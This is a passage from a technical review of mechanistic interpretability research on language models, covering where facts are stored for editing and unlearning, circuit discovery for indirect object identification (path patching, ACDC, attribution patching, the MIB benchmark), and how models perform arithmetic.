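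Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the best defense of localization. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they accept the negative result but attribute it to how tracing selects components. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to select components with a large effect on the output, including those that only extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing these components can leave the fact intact for other components to use. They recommend editing the MLPs that look the fact up, meaning those that add it to the representation of the subject.

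They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One task was to change the sport that the models associate with certain athletes. To find the lookup MLPs, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so there they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another. They first found the components that write the answer directly into the output, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

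They fine-tuned only the selected components and kept the number of trainable parameters the same across most selection methods. They then tested the edited facts in a different format, as multiple-choice questions. Models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the others. Edits guided by causal tracing did no better, and sometimes worse, than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase's findings.

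Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, while models with lookup edits recovered about 20%. This is good evidence that edits with the same immediate effect can leave behind different amounts of the old knowledge, a difference that a rewrite score doesn't measure.

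The advantage did not appear in every task. For example, most selection methods performed about equally at replacing the sport of every basketball player. The relearning test was informative only for the athlete task, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn under every method. Guo and colleagues also report recovering less of the original answer with probes after lookup edits, but they had used probes to choose those layers, so this result is less independent than the others.

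Their findings are closer to Meng and colleagues' hypothesis than the criticism of tracing suggests. The lookup MLPs play the role that Meng and colleagues proposed for middle-layer MLPs. The selection on CounterFact was also a mediation analysis, but it measured effects that pass through the extraction components instead of the total effect on the answer.

### Unlearning when the storage location is known

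In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights store a fact, so a failed edit could mean that the localization was wrong or that the location doesn't matter for editing. Two studies separated these possibilities by choosing in advance where a model would store new information. Both studied unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge instead of replacing it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained a model on 90% of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then trained it on the remaining 10%, updating only a random tenth of the value vectors, which are the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the output. Finally, they tried to remove that 10% of the data from the model by updating either the same value vectors or a different random tenth.

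Knowing the right location made no significant difference across two models and four unlearning methods. With one method in Llama-3.1-8B, the combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the wrong one. In a separate experiment on ordinarily trained models, updating random value vectors gave better results than updating those chosen by three existing localization methods. Lee and colleagues concluded that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work.

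Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They taught 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods targeted the weights that stored the data. On their measure, 0.5 means a method does not distinguish these weights from the rest, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

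For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest existing method, scored only 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses almost completely. A method given the correct weights scored 0.915. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on other people's data, the method given the weights leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that edits layers suggested by earlier tracing work, was the weakest at forgetting and leaked many of them. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted this fine-tuning attack as well as the method given the weights.

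The two studies are compatible if location matters little for suppressing an answer but more for preventing its return. Lee's group judged forgetting by the models' outputs, whereas Boglioni's group also tried to bring the information back. But the informed method in *LACUNA* also used a different training objective from its competitors, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of location from that of the objective. A stricter test would follow Lee's group in using one objective on both the correct weights and an equally large random set, and would then try to recover the data.

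*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameter vectors that encode a concept, but directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks.

### How researchers choose layers now

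Tracing is still a common way to choose layers for editing. *Moir* (2026) traces each of its six models and edits the range of neighboring layers with the largest total effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) edits different layers for different forms of a rule, because in GPT-J the formula and the verbal description traced to layers 2 to 4 and specific instances to layers 13 to 15.

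Some recent results favor tracing, but the comparisons are limited. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. Again, the agreement is between averages, which is compatible with Hase's results. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of Gemma3 worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, though three of the gains were below half a point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, since Hase's group found that early-to-middle layers work best.

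Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a stronger one. They edited every fact at every layer to find its best layer, then looked for the single layer that worked best for a whole dataset. In most of their tests on GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B, this fixed layer succeeded on more than 95% of edits. The largest shortfalls were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text:

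| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by causal mediation analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

The gap between the first two columns shows that choosing a layer for each fact could help on this dataset, but tracing did not identify the right layers. A fixed layer found on one dataset also worked well on others, so a researcher can choose one by trial edits without tracing the facts they want to change.

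Trial edits are therefore a better guide than tracing to which layer to edit when the goal is to change a model's answers. The correct location may matter more when the goal is to erase knowledge, but it is unclear whether tracing can find it. The experiments with known locations scattered the information at random. Ordinary training may instead concentrate a fact in particular layers, which would give a method that compares layers a better chance of finding it.

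## Indirect object identification: from single components to a circuit

Tracing a fact ranks layers and positions by their effect on the answer, but it doesn't show how the important components work together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to fully explain one behavior in GPT-2 small. They worked backward from the answer, looking at each step for attention heads that influenced the ones they had already found, and ended with a circuit of 26 heads.

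Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. The model needs no facts about the world to do this. It can find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case but reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, perhaps because it counts any word other than the correct name as an error.

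The corrupted prompts keep the templates but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the prompt has no single correct answer.

### Path patching

When a researcher patches an attention head in the ordinary way, every later component receives the changed output. A large effect could mean that the head writes the answer itself, or that it passes information to another head that does. Path patching separates these cases by changing only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver:

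1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and all other attention heads frozen at their original values. Save the value that the receiver computes from this altered input.
3. Run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's value with the one from step 2. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

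Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks any route through a third head. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a route counted as direct may pass through them. The result is a path-specific effect, like the one Meng's group measured by freezing the MLPs. After step 1, measuring each connection takes two more runs per prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any number of paths.

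### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang's group first used the final state at the last word as the receiver and tested every head as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. To check that they copy, the researchers passed various names through each head's weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

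Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. Patching these heads raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss from mistakes during training.

A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so the rest of the circuit must direct its attention to "Mary" instead of "John". An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key from each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys match best and copies information, called the value, from them. Wang's group therefore made the name movers' queries the next receiver. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 through this route had large effects and made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These are the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the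 subject, John), which normally steer the name movers away from "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John". They pass on one signal for which name is repeated and another for where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. When they used different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the names but swapped the positions of "Mary" and the first "John", it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The position signal therefore has the stronger effect.

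Patching through the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two more kinds of head, both active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, they attend to "B" and predict it. Induction heads rely on previous token heads, which record at "went" that the preceding word was "John".

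In this circuit, the induction heads help locate the first "John" instead of predicting "went". Patching in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with the names in different positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

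### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated the three they had found, replacing their outputs with averages over corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers added the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation to the circuit as backup name movers.

Four of the eight heads behave much like ordinary name movers, while others attend equally to both names or mainly to "John". The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

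Path patching had shown that the name movers have large direct effects, but they would seem almost irrelevant from the 5% drop alone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the situation to an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough. Corrupting only one input changes nothing, so noising can miss both. Such self-repair also occurs outside this task, but it usually compensates only partly for the lost component, so some of the effect remains visible.

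The complete circuit has these parts:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | Steer name movers away from "John" |
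| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | Lower the scores of names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | Compensate when name movers fail |

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit contains 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position. When Wang and colleagues ablated the rest, the logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit had 87% of the full model's performance. (An appendix lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74%.)

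A much smaller circuit, with only 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, did even better. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. If faithfulness were the only criterion, half of the published circuit would be unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

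|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every K. If the model has two redundant routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one, the circuit looks perfect until K removes that route. The circuit then fails while the model still succeeds. The measure that Arora and colleagues call completeness is closely related to the special case in which K is the whole circuit.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only some of them. The scores were small when K was random or consisted of one whole class of heads. The 13-head circuit failed these tests, so including the backup heads made the account more complete. But when the researchers searched for the worst K, adding one head at a time, they found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about as badly. One of the worst sets combined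 two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. These failures, which Wang and colleagues could not explain, show that components outside the circuit can matter a great deal once certain heads are removed.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with K gave a different logit difference from removing K alone. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the model's original logit difference, but this standard is easy to meet because they could choose a different K for each head. For two of the backup heads, the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

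The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet this increase counts in the head's favor.

The tests also leave the MLPs intact. Ablating any single MLP except the first had little effect, but ablating all the others together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose role the circuit doesn't describe.

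Wang's group also tested the circuit by using it to predict a failure. If the model predicts "Mary" by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John reduced it to 0.4%. These results support the account of duplicate detection, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

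### ACDC: testing every connection

Wang's group chose by hand which connections to test and when to stop. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with ACDC, the algorithm that Chintam and colleagues applied to gender bias. It starts with the whole network as the circuit and works backward from the output:

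1. Take one connection and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue with the next connection.

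GPT-2 small has about 33,000 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output, and ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each connection on every prompt. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so larger models quickly require much more compute.

On 50 prompts from one IOI template, ACDC finished in eight minutes on a single A100 processor. It selected nine heads, all from Wang's circuit, and Conmy and colleagues report that these are sufficient for the task. The run missed the negative name movers, and the appendix is inconsistent about whether it found the previous token heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 connections and found both classes, but it also kept many heads outside Wang's circuit.

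ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of measure. Conmy and colleagues took the 1,041 connections of Wang's circuit as the correct answer and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence but only 0.589 with the logit difference. With the logit difference, it never found the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, replacing activations with zeros instead of corrupted values reduced the AUC to 0.539. Wang's circuit is incomplete, so even a perfect AUC would show that ACDC agreed with earlier researchers, but not necessarily that it had found the model's actual mechanism.

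ACDC also has trouble with redundancy. If either of two heads is enough, removing the first changes nothing, so the algorithm discards it and then has to keep the second. Which head it keeps depends on the order of the tests, and the final circuit doesn't show that the other head could have taken its place. ACDC doesn't determine what any component does, either. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that automated methods leave researchers to interpret the components themselves.

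### Attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation changes. If a is the activation and g is this gradient in the clean run, then

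estimated change = (a corrupted − a clean) · g

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with values (1, 2) in the clean run and (3, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.4). The activation changes by (2, −1), so the estimate is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.4 = −1.4. Patching this activation should lower the logit difference by about 1.4.

One backward pass computes the gradients for every activation in the model. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), patching k components on n prompts takes on the order of n × k forward passes, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, regardless of k.

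*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the estimate to connections. Because the residual stream is a sum, a change in the sender's output along one connection changes the receiver's input by the same amount. EAP multiplies that change by the gradient at the receiver's input, and it can reuse the gradient for every connection into that receiver. It then ranks all the connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

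EAP had the highest AUC for recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. This was surprising because EAP's estimates were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. Syed and colleagues took the fitted slope of 0.53 as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by a factor of two. But a correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) would produce about the same slope even if the estimates were the right size on average.

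For circuit discovery, a rough ranking may be enough to separate important connections from the many unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, which improved recovery on the Python task.

### When the linear estimate fails

The gradient describes only small changes around the clean activation. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an activation a until a reaches 2.5, then stays flat. If a is 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, patching lowers the logit difference by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

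KL divergence causes the same problem for every connection. Its value in the clean run is 0, its minimum, so its gradient there is also 0. EAP therefore can't use the measure that worked best for ACDC on IOI.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this with integrated gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, *a* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five equal steps. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives an estimate of −2, much closer to the true effect of −2.5.

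EAP-IG blends the word embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. With five steps, it takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than testing every connection. Another version blends the internal activations instead. Hanna and colleagues found that it performs about as well but is slower, because the compute it needs grows with the depth of the model.

They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, gender bias and subject-verb agreement, and looked for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its connections. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and more faithful on many tasks. Yet both kinds overlapped heavily with circuits from actual patching, so a circuit can contain most of the expected components and still perform badly. Selecting connections by their true patching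 effects sometimes gave better circuits than either method, but it still scores each connection separately, although the connections' effects may depend on one another.

### MIB and the 2025 shared task

Comparisons on a few tasks in GPT-2 small leave open how well these methods work elsewhere. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues used IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method has to supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. Plotting their faithfulness against their size gives a curve, from which the benchmark derives two scores:

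- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and values above 1 mean that the circuits tend to outperform the full model.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. A score of 0 is best, because it means the circuits behave like the full model.

In 2025, the organizers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores on hidden test data. The table shows the scores for IOI in GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. The last three methods in the table are submissions.

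| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Actual patching of each connection | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Isolating path effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

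The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to prune. The improved edge selection method recomputes EAP-IG scores on resampled training data and discards connections that help in some samples and hurt in others. It also controls the balance between helpful and harmful connections. The method of isolating path effects scores whole routes from input to output. It did well in GPT-2 but was much worse than EAP-IG in Qwen.

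The CMD and CPR scores must come from different circuits, because a curve with an area of 1.85 can't be within 0.03 of 1 on average. Both circuits can be built from the same list of connection scores. As Hanna and colleagues explain, keeping the connections with the highest positive scores gives better performance, while ranking by absolute value preserves those that work against the answer. A CPR of 2.43 therefore measures how well a method finds helpful components. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining the model as it is, including its negative name movers.

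The CMD scores for IOI leave little room for improvement, but they may overstate how well the methods work. If the size axis is linear, the circuits researchers most want to interpret, those with under 5% of the connections, cover only a twentieth of it and barely affect the score.

The methods' scores differ more on harder tasks. On the difficult science questions in Llama-3.1, EAP-IG, which takes more computation, did slightly worse than EAP, with a CMD of 0.22 compared with 0.18. On simple multiple-choice questions in the same model, improved edge selection scored 0.45 and EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. They did not compare running times, and many submissions covered only the smaller models. The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task, so these scores are not a final ranking.

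MIB has a second track for methods that locate a particular variable, such as the country a city belongs to, in a hidden state. A method passes if swapping only that variable between two prompts changes the answer as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which learns suitable directions from examples, worked best, and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. For the country variable in Llama-3.1, distributed alignment search succeeded in 58% of cases on average across layers. Two nonlinear versions in the shared task reached 70%, but Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding one that the model uses.

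## Arithmetic

Indirect object identification requires a model to copy the right name from the prompt, but a question like "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" requires it to produce a number that the prompt doesn't contain. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) used activation patching to find where language models do this. Later studies of how the components there produce the result give explanations that sound incompatible. One describes a large collection of rules of thumb, and another describes a calculation with angles.

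### Pairs of questions

Stolfo and colleagues studied four models: GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, they used six wordings from earlier work, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and "25 + 7 =" for addition. They put two solved examples of the same operation before each question. For each wording, they generated 50 pairs of questions that differed only in the operands. Operands and results went up to 300, because the GPT-J tokenizer splits larger numbers into several tokens. LLaMA and Goat treat every digit as a separate token, so the researchers used only single-digit results for those two models. Overall accuracy was 67.8% for GPT-J, 59.9% for Pythia, 97.2% for LLaMA and 85.6% for Goat.

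The mediators were the outputs of whole MLPs and whole attention layers at each token position, since testing every neuron in models of this size was impractical. In each pair, the researchers patched one output at a time from a first question, whose result is r, into a second, whose result is r′. If P is a probability in the ordinary run of the second question and P* is the same probability in the patched run, the indirect effect is

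IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

The first term is the relative increase in the probability of the imported result, r, and the second is the decrease in the probability of the original result, r′, divided by its new probability. Suppose, hypothetically, that a patch raises the probability of r from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of r′ from 0.60 to 0.30. The terms are then 2 and 1, and the IE is their average, 1.5.

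Like the ratios in the gender-bias study, this measure can become very large when a probability is close to zero, so Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment in GPT-J with differences in log probability. They found the same important sites.

In a second experiment, they kept the operands and changed the operator, for example by asking for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum.

### From the operands to the last token

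In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, changing the operands produced large effects in three parts of the network:

1. the MLP in the first layer, at the tokens of the operands;
2. the attention outputs in layers 11 to 18, at the last token of the question;
3. the MLPs around layer 20, also at the last token, with a peak at layers 19 and 20.

A large effect at the operands is expected, because those are the tokens that change. The other two sites suggest that early layers encode the numbers, attention carries them to the end of the question, and the late MLPs there compute the result. Changing the operator instead of the operands gave similar results, with the same two sites at the last token. The effect of the last-token MLPs peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operations.

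The order differs in factual recall, where MLPs at the subject add information before attention moves it. The effects alone don't show that the late MLPs produce the result. An MLP that only passed on the operands would also have a large effect, because the operands differ between the two questions.

### Two questions with the same answer

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether a component carries the operands or only the result by pairing questions with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. A component that carries the operands still has different outputs in the two runs, so patching it can disturb the prediction. Patching should have no effect if the component carries only the result, because its output is then the same in both runs.

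They summarized the outcome with a measure of relative importance, which is the share of the total effect of all MLPs that comes from the last-token MLPs in the upper half of the network:

relative importance = Σ log(IE + 1) over the late last-token MLPs / Σ log(IE + 1) over all MLPs

| Model and questions | Different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
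| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |

The late MLPs lost most of their importance in every model when the result was held constant. In GPT-J, the first MLP at the operands kept its large effect, and the attention outputs had their largest effects in much the same layers as before. This is the expected pattern if attention carries operands and late MLPs write the result.

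Part of the drop comes from the formula, however. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of r′ from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises that of r by 10%. The two terms are 0.111 and 0.100, and the IE is about 0.106. If r and r′ are the same number, the same fall from 0.50 to 0.45 makes the first term −0.100 and the second 0.111. They nearly cancel, leaving an IE of about 0.006. In general, the formula for a shared result reduces to

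IE = (P* − P)² / (2 × P × P*)

Squaring the change shrinks small effects far more than large ones. If the late MLPs have many moderate effects and the MLPs at the operands have a few strong ones, the late MLPs' share will fall even if nothing else changes.

Two other observations support the control without relying on the size of this drop. Among the last-token MLPs of GPT-J, the largest effects moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18 when both questions had the same result. Squaring makes small effects smaller but shouldn't change which layer has the largest one. Stolfo and colleagues also found that, for these pairs, patching layers 19 and 20 was more likely to turn a wrong answer into the right one, while patching the layers around 14 and 15 was more likely to do the opposite. An MLP output that represents the result, 32, fits both questions, but one that still represents the operands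 25 and 7 conflicts with the operands 14 and 18 elsewhere in the network.

### Retrieving a number and recalling a fact

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the late MLPs in GPT-J are active whenever the model has to output a number. They used questions of the form "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pencils. How many pencils does Paul have?", which require a number but no calculation. The relative importance of the late MLPs was only 8.7%, and the main site was at the name of the item in question.

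To compare arithmetic with factual recall, they used statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and patched between subjects that fit the same relation. The late MLPs had a relative importance of 4.2%, and the main effect was in early MLPs at the subject, as Meng's group had found. Meng's group had corrupted the subject with random noise, whereas both subjects here were real, so the early effect is not merely a product of the noise.

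The late MLPs can still matter when their share is low, because the share also falls when the effects elsewhere are strong. The researchers therefore patched each of the 4,096 coordinates of layer 19's MLP output separately and listed the 400 with the largest effects for each task. Two random lists of this length would have 9.8% of their entries in common on average (400 divided by 4,096).

| Tasks compared | Shared coordinates |
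|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10% |

The lists of coordinates for arithmetic and facts overlap no more than expected by chance. The lists for arithmetic and number retrieval overlap at about twice the chance level, perhaps because the answer to both tasks is a number. These comparisons don't weight coordinates by effect size, so a weak coordinate near the bottom of a list counts as much as the strongest one.

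### Questions with three operands

Pythia 2.8B correctly answered only 0.9% of questions with three operands, such as "What is the difference between 20 and the ratio between 12 and 4?". Apart from early MLPs at the operands, only the last layer had a notable effect, and the late MLPs had a relative importance of 13.5%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 templates, the model answered 39.7% correctly. Patching now showed the same site in the middle-to-late MLPs as for questions with two operands, with a relative importance of 24.7%. As with the common-sense judgments in GPT-2, a clear site appeared only after the model had learned the task.

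The same-result control was less conclusive here. In the fine-tuned model, the late MLPs' share fell only from 24.7% to 13.6%. One possible reason is that these questions have intermediate results. Both 20 − 12 ÷ 4 and 19 − 10 ÷ 5 equal 17, but the divisions give 3 and 2, and the late MLPs may carry those values too. The fine-tuned model also got most questions wrong, so the correct result often wasn't the number it had computed.

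### Neurons that respond to numerical patterns

Even the clearer results for two operands don't show how the late MLPs obtain 32 from 25 and 7. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated this by studying individual MLP neurons, mainly in Llama3-8B. They repeated the main analyses on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

Their prompts were expressions such as "226 − 68 =", without solved examples, and they kept only those that the model completed correctly. They patched each attention head and MLP with its activation from another random expression, such as "21 + 17 =", and scored the effect with Stolfo's two-term formula. Information took a route similar to the one in GPT-J. Three heads in Llama3-8B were important for all four operations, and each copied one token to the end of the prompt. Head 21 in layer 16 copied the first operand, head 2 in layer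 2 the operator, and head 13 in layer 15 the second operand. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

With these heads and all the MLPs, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. This score is based on the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, which is a looser standard than accuracy. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and the top token has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers incorrectly.

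Linear probes could decode the answer at the last token from layer 16 onward, so Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in those layers' MLPs one at a time. Few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5%, and replacing the rest with their average activations was enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so they treated the four operations as having separate circuits.

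They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. Many of the plots showed simple patterns, which they called heuristics:

- A range neuron responds when an operand or the result lies in some interval. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- A modulo neuron responds to a remainder. One in layer 17 is active when the operands leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5.
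- A digit-pattern neuron responds to particular digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- A few neurons respond when the two operands are equal, and some neurons for division promote a small set of unrelated results.

Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of results that fit their pattern. Others respond to one operand and pass on information that later neurons can use. Several patterns together can identify the answer even when no single one does. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the logits of every number from 150 to 180, a second those of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178 as the best candidates. Of these, the third raises only 158, the correct answer. Chughtai's group had found a similar sum of partial contributions in factual recall.

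An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. The 91% figure is weak evidence by itself because the list of candidate heuristics is long. The modulo heuristics alone allow 83 different remainders for each operand or result. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the categories by looking at the plots.

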